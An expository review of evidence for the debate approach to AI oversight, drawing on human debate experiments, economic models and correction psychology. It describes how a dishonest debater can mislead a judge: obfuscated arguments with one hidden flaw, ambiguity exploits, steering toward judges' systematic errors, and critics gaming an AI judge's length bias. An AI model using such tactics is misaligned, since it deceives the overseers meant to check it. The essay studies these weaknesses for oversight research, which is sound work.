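# Is It Easier to Correct Persuasion Than to Produce It? The Evidence

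## The assumption and how it can be tested

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the system that the judge picked. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea and stated the claim it depends on, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a system trained to win does best by telling the truth, because an equally skilled opponent will expose anything else. If it fails, the same training produces systems that are good at deceiving the judge.

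The claim concerns human judges as much as machines, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as the psychology of false beliefs, lie detection, fact-checking and courtroom advocacy. Few researchers in those fields asked the question in the form that debate needs.

### The debate procedure

Irving and colleagues start from how much help a supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result on sight. For harder tasks, a person cannot judge an answer even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this difficulty to grow as AI systems match or exceed human abilities. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be flawed too, so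 the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second needs a chance to answer that reply.

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner, and may be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Nobody assigns positions, so both debaters may give the same answer and neither has to lie. After training, developers can skip the argument and just use the answer.

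Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge only has to settle the point at which one side ran out of replies, without comparing all the world's destinations. Provided both debaters can foresee which arguments would succeed, the one line of argument they pursued is evidence about all those they didn't. The critic's job is also easier than in a school debating contest, since finding one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough.

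"AI Safety via Debate" treated the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, and offered only slight evidence for it. The paper gave an encouraging theorem about idealised judges who never err. It also reported an experiment without people, in which the debaters were search programs and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine false labels worked best. The only evidence from people came from informal games in which two players described a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge, and the honest player usually won.

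*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for the missing experiments. Language models could not yet sustain a debate, so the paper proposed putting people in all three roles, two debaters and a judge, and testing whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If debaters are recruited at random, honesty may win merely because most people have had little practice at lying under challenge. The paper therefore called for practised debaters who know more than the judge, and a false answer plausible enough to defend. The experimenter has to know the truth, and the judge needs at least a few facts to check.

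They also wanted no "tells". In the cat-or-dog game, a judge can ruin the test by giving each player 15 seconds to list as many details of the picture as possible. This is easy for an honest player and hard for a human liar, but a fluent AI liar might have no trouble with it.

Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who adjusts when someone reveals the bias could end up with unbiased debates, but one who welcomes evidence that fits their views and resists objections could end up with worse answers than before. Their intuition was that debate works above some threshold of judge ability, but they did not know whether people are above it.

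Seven years later, the request has been only partly met. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still asks for trials of such procedures with human participants. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found little empirical work on judges' cognitive biases in this setting. Researchers have begun to do such work. For example, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a test of whether deliberate rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage when the correct answer is known.

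### What "easier" could mean

Refuting a lie might be easier than telling one in the sense that it takes less effort, meaning less time, less knowledge and fewer words. The one-flaw rule is a reason to think so. Two reasons to doubt it are the common complaint that nonsense takes a minute to produce and an afternoon to refute, and the possibility of an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument with so many steps that the critic cannot find the bad one. Effort matters in a debate because both sides have the same number of words and, ideally, the same ability, so a critic who needs ten times the liar's space will run out.

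"Easier" might instead refer to belief, in which case the test is whether a correction changes people's beliefs as much as the falsehood did. Most of the psychology research measures this. In a typical experiment, one group reads a false claim, another reads the claim and then a correction, and the researchers compare how strongly each group believes the claim afterwards. The person who made the false claim usually gets no chance to reply to the correction.

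Overseeing an AI system instead requires the judge to pick the true answer after hearing both sides. A correction can weaken a false belief without changing the verdict. Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident in a false claim. A skilled advocate raises that to 80%, and a truthful critic then lowers it to 60%. The critic has undone 20 of the 30 points, or two thirds of the shift, and a psychologist would reasonably report an effective correction. But the judge still thinks the false claim is more likely than not, and so rules for the dishonest advocate.

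A weak correction can also be enough for the right verdict. Suppose the judge's confidence in a false claim starts at 40%, rises to 55% and falls back to 48%. The critic has reversed less than half of the increase, but the verdict is right because the judge's confidence is below 50%. So we cannot tell the outcome of a debate from the strength of the correction without also knowing the judge's initial confidence and how much the falsehood raised it.

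Methods for turning the verdict into a reward vary. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes one in which an AI judge picks between two answers and each argument earns a reward based on the judge's confidence. An argument's reward is the judge's internal score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, which equals the logarithm of the odds. If the judge ends at 60% for the false answer, as in the first example, the false argument would earn ln(0.6/0.4), or about +0.41, and the true one −0.41. Training would then make arguments like the liar's more common and arguments like the critic's less common. Undoing two thirds of the shift would shrink the critic's penalty but would not turn it into a reward.

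### Winning on average and winning reliably

Now suppose a judge picks the truthful side in 600 of 1,000 debates, each between one truthful and one lying debater. That 60% accuracy is close to the 57.6% that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports for people who had read a debate between AI systems. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the truthful side averages +0.2 per debate and the lying side −0.2. Honesty therefore scores better on average, although 400 of the 1,000 wins reward a falsehood.

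Whether 60% accuracy is good enough depends on how the 400 errors are distributed. If every question carries the same 40% risk of error, the errors are noise, and with enough debates training should still favour honesty. But the same 60% could come from a judge who is right 70% of the time on 800 of the questions and 20% of the time on the other 200 (560 correct verdicts plus 40). On those 200 questions, a debater who argues for the truth scores an average of −0.6. A system that can recognise these questions will learn to lie on them and be honest on the rest. And since the rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, training could end with both giving the false one and neither pointing out the error.

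The digit experiment produced a small real example of this. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were scattered fairly widely, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest program could not point to the blank space that rules out an 8. That is probably right, but the pattern is also what one would expect from exploitation, since the debaters found a weakness in the judge and the rules.

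A 2025 post from UK AISI, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the problem more exactly. Suppose people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters could learn to steer disputes toward those questions. If ε is 2% and every dispute ends up in that 2%, the judge will be wrong nearly every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI-written research, where optimisation pressure would concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Adding judges helps only in part. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that juries reduce error when the jurors' mistakes are relatively independent, but can amplify it when they share a bias.

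*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran between people at OpenAI in late 2019. They first planned to compare judges' accuracy statistically with simpler baselines, but dropped that plan because they wanted honest strategies to have a "fundamental, systematic advantage". Their target became more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for each. Their early free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Many experiments are built to detect a truth advantage of a few percentage points in a large sample, and an advantage that small falls well short of this target.

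### Effect sizes, discrimination and suspicion

Psychologists usually report how far a message moves people as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

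Suppose that 50%, 80% and 60% in the earlier example are group averages and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The falsehood then has an effect of d = 30/20 = 1.5, and the correction has an effect of d = 20/20 = 1.0, which is large. Yet if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 69% of the corrected group are still above 50% and would give the wrong verdict. If the falsehood had raised the average only to 60%, a correction of the same size would have lowered it to 40%, and about 69% would have given the right verdict. d does not show which side of the midpoint people end up on. It also depends on how varied the participants are: with a standard deviation of 40, the same 20-point correction would be d = 0.5.

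Measuring only how much people believe false statements can also mislead. People may accept many false statements because they cannot tell true from false, or because they accept nearly everything. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments. Accepting a true statement is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a false statement is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. The table shows three imaginary judges, who each see 100 true and 100 false statements.

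| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60% |
| Suspicious | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| Discriminating | 80 | 20 | 60 | 80% |

The suspicious judge is no better than the trusting one at telling true from false, and rejects 60 of the 100 true statements. But a researcher who showed people only false statements would rate the suspicious judge as highly as the discriminating one, since each accepts 20 of them. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* separates the ability to tell true news from false from the general tendency to doubt news, because they call for different remedies. Gullible people need more scepticism, while people who already doubt too much need more trust in reliable sources.

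In a debate between two opposing answers, general suspicion does not help the judge choose the true one, because it lowers confidence in both sides and leaves the choice between them unchanged. But bias towards one's own views, which Hubeny and colleagues treat as a further source of false alarms, favours whichever debater argues for what the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues listed this bias first among their reasons to worry.

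Suspicion does change verdicts in a variant where one system proposes an answer, a critic assesses it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that accepting a wrong answer is then the worse error, because it teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If half the proposed answers are right, 43% of the trusting judge's rewards go to wrong answers, compared with 33% for the suspicious judge and 20% for the discriminating one. However, the suspicious judge also leaves 60% of the right answers unrewarded.

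## Formal models of when the truthful side wins

Economists modelled a process similar to debate decades before AI researchers began studying debate. In their models, an uninformed decision-maker hears from parties who know the facts and who each want a particular decision. How closely the decision fits the facts depends mostly on what a party can say when the facts don't support the decision it wants.

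### When parties can hide evidence but not forge it

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published the classic result in 1986. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise it in *Competition in Persuasion*, if some party wants the facts known whatever they turn out to be, the only equilibrium is one in which all the facts come out. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

For example, suppose a customer tells a judge that a boiler was faulty when sold, and the shop says it was sound. Both know the truth and have a copy of the inspection report. Either can withhold the report, but neither can alter or forge it, so the judge will believe it if either side produces it. The customer therefore gains by producing it if the boiler was faulty, and the shop gains by producing it if the boiler was sound. A pattern in which reports of a fault stayed hidden could not last, because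 the judge would be unsure and the customer could do better by producing the report.

If the judge heard only from the shop, she would have to reason from its silence. A shop with a good report would show it, so a shop that shows nothing probably has a bad one. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, notes that this inference can push people to reveal even mediocre or mildly damaging evidence, because silence would look worse. But that pressure exists only if the judge draws the inference. An opponent with the same documents makes the inference unnecessary, which is a good theoretical reason for hearing two sides.

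The result also requires that each party be able to produce evidence about the other's case. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works or stay silent. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug probably works. Each company sells to 25% of customers if both stay silent and 34% if both reveal. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent and customers learn nothing. If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would publish the results, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

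Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that their model also assumes no party can drown out the others by sending many useless messages. Their listener processes every message without spending time or effort, so the worst a party can do is contribute nothing. A person with only ten minutes to read a transcript may miss the useful messages among the useless ones.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, asked whether an arbitrator should hear two opposed parties or investigate alone. Shin found that hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator's own investigation would leave him as well informed, on average, as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well. Suppose an employer and a worker disagree about unpaid overtime. If the employer is right, it has records to prove it 90% of the time. If the worker is right, she has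 proof only 30% of the time. Neither can forge evidence, and neither produces any. This would happen 10% of the time if the employer were right and 70% of the time if the worker were. Starting from even odds, the arbitrator should put the worker's chance of being right at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, and rule for her even though she has proved nothing.

Part of Shin's result may simply reflect how much information each side has, since, as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe his model, the two advocates get two independent looks at the facts and the lone investigator gets one. Other models favour advocates less. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared a court that weighs each side's most favourable piece of evidence with a neutral one that averages all the evidence it collects, and found that neither method is always better. *A Theorem on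 Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) showed that when disclosure is costly, adding another informed party can leave the listener worse off, because each party may then disclose less.

### When parties can forge

If documents can be forged, the judge in the boiler dispute can no longer believe one on sight. This is the only step of the argument that forgery undermines, but the rest depends on it. A shop that sold a faulty boiler can now forge a report showing no faults, leaving the judge with two contradictory documents.

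A rational listener learns nothing from a speaker who wants the same verdict whatever the truth and can lie without effort or penalty. Little's proof of this covers a single speaker. If some message moved the listener toward the speaker's preferred verdict, the speaker would send it regardless of the facts, so a rational listener would ignore it. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, notes that two speakers with conflicting interests inform the listener no better when they too can lie without effort or penalty.

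Vaccari's own model falls between those in which lying carries no penalty and those in which it is impossible. A judge should choose option A if a certain number is above zero and option B if it is below. Two advocates, one for each option, know the number, and each reports a number to the judge. A truthful report carries no penalty, and the penalty for a false one grows with its distance from the truth. There is an equilibrium in which the judge always chooses correctly, but it depends on her peculiar belief that any unexpected report comes from an advocate who deliberately harmed his own case. That equilibrium disappears when Vaccari requires her beliefs to be more sensible. Each advocate then tells the truth some of the time and exaggerates the rest of the time, and the judge is sometimes wrong. When the advocates are evenly matched, she follows whichever report is more extreme.

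The truth still helps the side it favors. Suppose the true number is +2 and the penalty for a lie equals its distance from the truth. The advocate for A can report +5 by exaggerating by 3 points, while the advocate for B has to move 7 points from the truth to report −5. If the truth is far enough from zero, the penalty for a lie that crosses zero outweighs the benefit of winning, so lies do the most damage when the truth is close to zero.

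An AI debater is penalized for a falsehood only if the opponent exposes it and the judge understands the exposure. Debate therefore has to create the penalty for lying that Vaccari assumes from the start.

### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable step

The 2018 debate paper puts the liar at a disadvantage by making them defend smaller and smaller claims until the judge can check one directly. Barnes and colleagues restate the argument with a long computation. Suppose it has 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion), too many for the judge to rerun, and the liar announces a false final result. The honest debater asks the liar what state the computation was in halfway through. Since the starting state is right and the final one is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, whatever the liar answers. The honest debater picks a half with an error and asks for the state at its midpoint. After 40 such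 rounds, the two sides disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In its terms, a judge limited to a feasible amount of time can settle any question in the class PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the questions a computer could answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it took. Many are thought to be far beyond what such a judge could answer alone, or even verify when given an answer.

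The proof assumes perfect play, so the honest debater must know in every round which half contains the error. If it picks correctly 99% of the time, it gets through all 40 rounds with a probability of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If there is only one error and it has to guess each time, its chance is about one in a trillion. The judge must also be right about the last step, because the entire verdict depends on it. Finally, each midpoint must be short enough to state exactly, a condition Barnes and colleagues had trouble meeting when they tried the method with people.

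### The debates between people, 2019 to 2020

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used members of their team and hired contractors as debaters. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the problem is to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. They dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed the answer but nobody could explain it.

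In free-form debates, dishonest debaters evaded awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or asking a question of their own to regain control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that framework. Judges tended to do worse when the honest debater spent the debate attacking this framework without building a case of their own.

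The team responded with rules that narrowed the dispute. In each round, both debaters wrote two to four short claims at the same time, then objected to each other's. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. They told the judge that exactly one debater was being truthful, so that catching a lie would decide the debate.

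Under these rules, a liar could exploit ambiguity. In a demonstration debate, the liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, the liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7 and the claim about them is true, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the total would follow, but the claim is false. The liar can pick whichever meaning suits the objection. In the physics debates, "the displacement of the iceberg" could be used in the same way, because it might or might not include the air inside. Honest debaters could not reliably explain the switch to the judge in the 250 characters allowed for an argument, and judges could not simply penalise vagueness because honest debaters were vague too.

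The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement, with no knowledge of anything said since. When asked what "between" means, the copy does not know which meaning will be convenient later. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack, and if they vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the players rewound the debate when an answer came as a surprise, or called in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. The researchers also found it promising in several of their practical examples.

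The next problem came up when Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, they squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. She could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

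### A long argument with one hidden flaw

*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes how to build such obfuscated arguments deliberately. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater chooses a relevant statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but neither debater knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new statement that is about 50% likely to be true, and keeps repeating the process.

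After ten rounds the argument has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps, and exactly one of them is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but thinks each step is 99.9% likely to be right. If the debate narrows to one step and the honest debater has to guess which branch to follow each time, it reaches the false step in one of every 1,024 debates. In the others it attacks a true statement, and a careful judge rules against it.

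Checking a sample of steps hardly helps the judge. Suppose she thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be honest, with every step true, or obfuscated, with one false step. She checks 50 steps at random and finds no mistake. An honest argument always passes this test, and an obfuscated one passes it 95% of the time, so her confidence that the argument is honest rises from 50% to about 51%. To reach 90%, she would have to check 911 steps, which defeats the purpose of a debate. If the false conclusion needed 100 false steps, 50 checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

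Distrusting long chains of reasoning would also mean distrusting some honest arguments. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for their physics questions, each had about 30 steps before they were halfway through. Many of the disagreements at the ends of the branches were tiny, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. They think experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they could not prove to a layperson in checkable steps, because part of that confidence comes from experience. An expert may sense that an argument is approaching a problem in the wrong way but be unable to show the judge why.

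As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. Their work shows that a skilled debater can use this tactic, but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. They had no fix, and concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or would survive a few errors.

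### Two protocols that limit the liar's advantage

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In the earlier proof, both debaters could compute without limit. According to Elasky and colleagues, the honest debater in the new protocol needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. Roughly, the debate is about the result of a set procedure, some of whose steps may call for human judgement. One debater reports the result. The other can carry out the procedure too, find the step where their results diverge, and point the judge to it. A dishonest debater with far more computation must still misreport a step that the honest debater has worked out for itself.

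This removes the obfuscated argument when such a procedure exists and the honest debater can carry it out in full. It doesn't help an expert who knows the answer by intuition and has no such procedure.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has the critic estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw in an argument. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to say where an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose a dishonest prover argues that a huge number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The estimator knows that the number is not prime but not where its factors are, so it gives probabilities that reflect this uncertainty. If the prover does not know where the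 factors are either, it cannot improve on those probabilities and gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An honest argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps to be true fails this condition. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance and treats the steps as independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36%. An argument that rests on hundreds of separate pieces of evidence would pass if most of them could be slightly doubtful without affecting the result. The protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscation but rejects some true conclusions whose only known support is a long, fragile chain of steps. It is unknown how many important questions have stable arguments.

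### Judges who make systematic errors

Both protocols still depend on a correct human judgement at the end. In the narrowing procedure, debaters choose where to go next in each round, so they can steer toward questions that people get wrong. A liar whose argument has a flaw that others could find can still win if the final step is one that people misjudge. AI judges have shown the same weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes critics that quickly came to dominate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers.

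Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed this problem in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, they argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They stress that a jury has to judge reliably in the worst case, on whichever claims a debater can steer it to, and that good average accuracy does not ensure this.

Arithmetic shows why a jury's diversity matters more than its size. If five jurors each have an independent 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong only 6% of the time. But on a question where each juror has an 80% chance of error, the majority is wrong 94% of the time, and a larger jury would do even worse. Now suppose each of three jurors misjudges a fixed 2% of claims, and a debater can steer the dispute to any of 10,000 claims. If the jurors all misjudge the same claims, the debater has 200 winning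 claims to choose from, exactly as with one judge. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 12, though a debater who can search all 10,000 may still find one of them. The paper leaves open how to weigh jurors' confidence, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

### What only experiments can supply

No theorem can establish how far people's blind spots overlap, how often judges err on small, apparently checkable statements, or whether those errors follow a pattern that a debater could learn. These are empirical questions about people. There is reason to expect a pattern, since *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites evidence that even trained judges anchor on numbers they have just heard, show hindsight bias and make mistakes in statistical reasoning.

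Among the economic models, Milgrom and Roberts's result requires a judge who notices a decisive document among many irrelevant ones, and Shin's requires one who counts silence against the party that should have had proof. Both tasks become harder if one side can flood the other with material. If a debate has no other penalty for lying, what a liar loses depends on how much the judge's belief in a claim falls when a critic shows that it is false. If exposed claims keep much of their influence, a debater loses little by lying, even against a critic who finds every flaw.

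## How much of a false belief a correction removes

A claim keeps some of its influence after people learn that it is false. They go on reasoning from it, often while remembering that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The best-known demonstration is a story about a warehouse fire that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, then at the University of Michigan, used in a 1994 paper and many researchers have reused since.

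### The warehouse fire

Participants read a booklet of short messages about a fire investigation, one per page, and may not turn back. An early message reports that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator corrects this, saying the closet was empty before the fire. A control group reads the same booklet, except that the early message describes the closet as empty.

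*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) gives detailed results for an experiment of this design with 64 students. After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the story and ten that required inferences, such as what might have caused the toxic fumes or why the fire was so intense. The last two questions checked whether they had noticed a correction. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers consistent with paint and gas having been stored carelessly.

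The control group gave an average of 1.3 answers suggesting carelessness or chemicals, which some people will suspect in any warehouse fire. Students who read the correction seven pages after the claim gave 3.5, and those who read it on the next page gave 4.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Forgetting the correction does not explain why both groups gave more of these answers than the control group. Everyone who read it seven pages later recalled it, as did 91% of those who read it on the next page, and excluding the few who didn't recall it did not change the pattern.

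That experiment had no group that read the claim without a correction, so it could not show the correction's effect. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) added one. Students who read only the claim made 3.88 inferences about paint and gas on average, and students who also read the correction made 3.40. A third group, who read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, made 1.13. The claim therefore added about 2.75 inferences, and the correction removed 0.48 of them, or 17%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so even that reduction could be due to chance.

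These counts probably overstate the damage to a verdict. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all 61 students named the paint and gas, although almost 65% had mentioned them somewhere without contradicting them. The correction can't explain the low figure, since two of the three groups never saw it. But the gap between the two percentages means that a false claim can affect many small explanations without becoming the answer to the main question, which is the one a debate judge has to settle. However, a judge also makes many small inferences while following a long argument, and a discredited claim could still influence those.

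Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the 1994 experiment in French with 44 adults, who divided ten points among four possible explanations for each feature of the fire. They found the effect again. They also question how to interpret the control groups in two experiments that Connor Desai and Reimers published in 2019. Those groups read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. They mentioned paint and gas as often as people who had first read the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as a sign that the correction itself had planted the idea. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may just as well have worked, with people in both conditions merely guessing. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, truthful critics have a problem, because it is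 hard to refute a claim without repeating it.

### Why a discredited claim lingers

An early explanation was that people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and then fail to find them all. The 1992 results count against this explanation, because students who read the correction on the next page had almost no time to draw conclusions, and the claim influenced them just as much.

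The two leading explanations today are that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's understanding of the event and that the reader fails to retrieve the correction. On the first account, readers build a mental model of the fire in which paint and gas cause the fumes and explosions. A bare retraction removes the cause and leaves the effects unexplained, so people fall back on the only explanation they have. The results from the group that read about the shop across the street support this account. In that group, 80% of the students could say what the shop sold, but they rarely used those materials to explain the fire, so remembering paint and gas was not enough without a causal role for them in the story.

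Johnson and Seifert tested the same idea by giving some students another explanation for the fire. Of 81 students, those who read the claim with no correction made an average of 4.32 inferences about paint and gas, and those who read that the closet was empty made 4.14. A third group, who also read that petrol-soaked rags had been found in suspicious circumstances, made 2.60. That was close to the 2.10 made by students who read about the rags but never about the paint or gas. However, the third group still mentioned the paint or gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 for students who had never read about them.

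Failed retrieval of the correction could explain that remainder. According to Laurent and colleagues, the false claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. A cue such as a question about fumes automatically brings back the claim, while recalling the correction takes deliberate effort. Someone can therefore report the correction accurately when asked about it and still overlook it when explaining the fumes. The two accounts are compatible, and each fits some of the results better than the other.

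A debate can make a false belief easier to correct than it was in this experiment, for two reasons. A judge with a transcript can reread the correction, which should help with retrieval, and a critic who defends a rival answer offers a replacement for the false one. But the rules let a critic win by finding a single flaw, and a critic who does only that leaves the judge without a replacement, like the students who learned that the closet was empty.

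### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Researchers can compare three groups: people who read only a false claim, people who read the claim and a correction, and a control group that reads neither. The misinformation effect is how far the claim moved people, which is the difference between the claim-only and control groups. The correction effect is how far the correction moved them back, which is the difference between the claim-only and correction groups. The persistence effect is how much of the claim's influence remained, which is the difference between the correction and control groups. Some experiments instead measure the same people at different times.

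*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated all three in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) covering 52 samples and 6,878 people. The table shows its results beside those of the 1993 fire experiment, using the shop group in place of people who read neither message.

| Effect | Groups compared | 1993 fire experiment (inferences) | Chan and colleagues (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
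| Misinformation | Claim only, neither | 2.75 | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Correction | Claim only, claim and correction | 0.48 | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Persistence | Claim and correction, neither | 2.27 | 0.75 to 1.06 |

All three averages are large, or nearly so, by the rule of thumb for effect sizes. The corrections in these experiments reduced belief in the false claims but left much of it in place. If scores follow a bell curve, a persistence effect of 0.75 to 1.06 means that the average person who has read the correction still believes the claim more strongly than 77% to 86% of people who never saw the claim.

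Corrections removed roughly half of the false belief, perhaps more, and these numbers don't allow a more precise estimate. Dividing the correction effect by the misinformation effect gives 37% to 55%, while subtracting the share that persisted from 100% gives 56% to 76%. The two methods would agree if the correction and persistence effects added up to the misinformation effect, as they do in a single experiment with one common spread of scores, such as the one in the fire column. In the last column they don't add up, presumably because the averages draw on different comparisons with different spreads.

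Other meta-analyses produced smaller figures. Walter and Murphy (2018) found an average correction effect of r = .35, according to a later article quoted in Chan and Albarracin's (2025) *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. This r is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and .35 corresponds to a d of about 0.75. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, measured how much influence a false claim still had after a correction. Across 32 studies and 6,527 people, they found r = −.05, or a d of about 0.10 in size, which was only just statistically significant (p = .045). If that is right, the average person who has read a correction differs very little from someone who never saw the claim.

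Both teams found that some of the false belief remains after a correction, but one put the persistence effect at 0.10 and the other at 0.75 or more. The estimate evidently depends heavily on which experiments each team included and what those experiments measured. A debate designer therefore can't use either average to predict how much a particular falsehood will persist.

### The dispute over science misinformation

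In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, such as those about vaccines and climate change. They concluded that the corrections were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.19, not statistically significant). An article on Giving Compass, a site for charitable donors, put this more bluntly, saying that people believed the misinformation "as much before as after the debunk."

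This conclusion rests on a number that Chan and Albarracín called the debunking effect. They put a minus sign in front of the persistence effects and averaged them with the correction effects, which are mostly positive. Zero on this scale means that corrections removed about as much of the false belief as they left, so the number does not measure how much people's beliefs changed after a correction.

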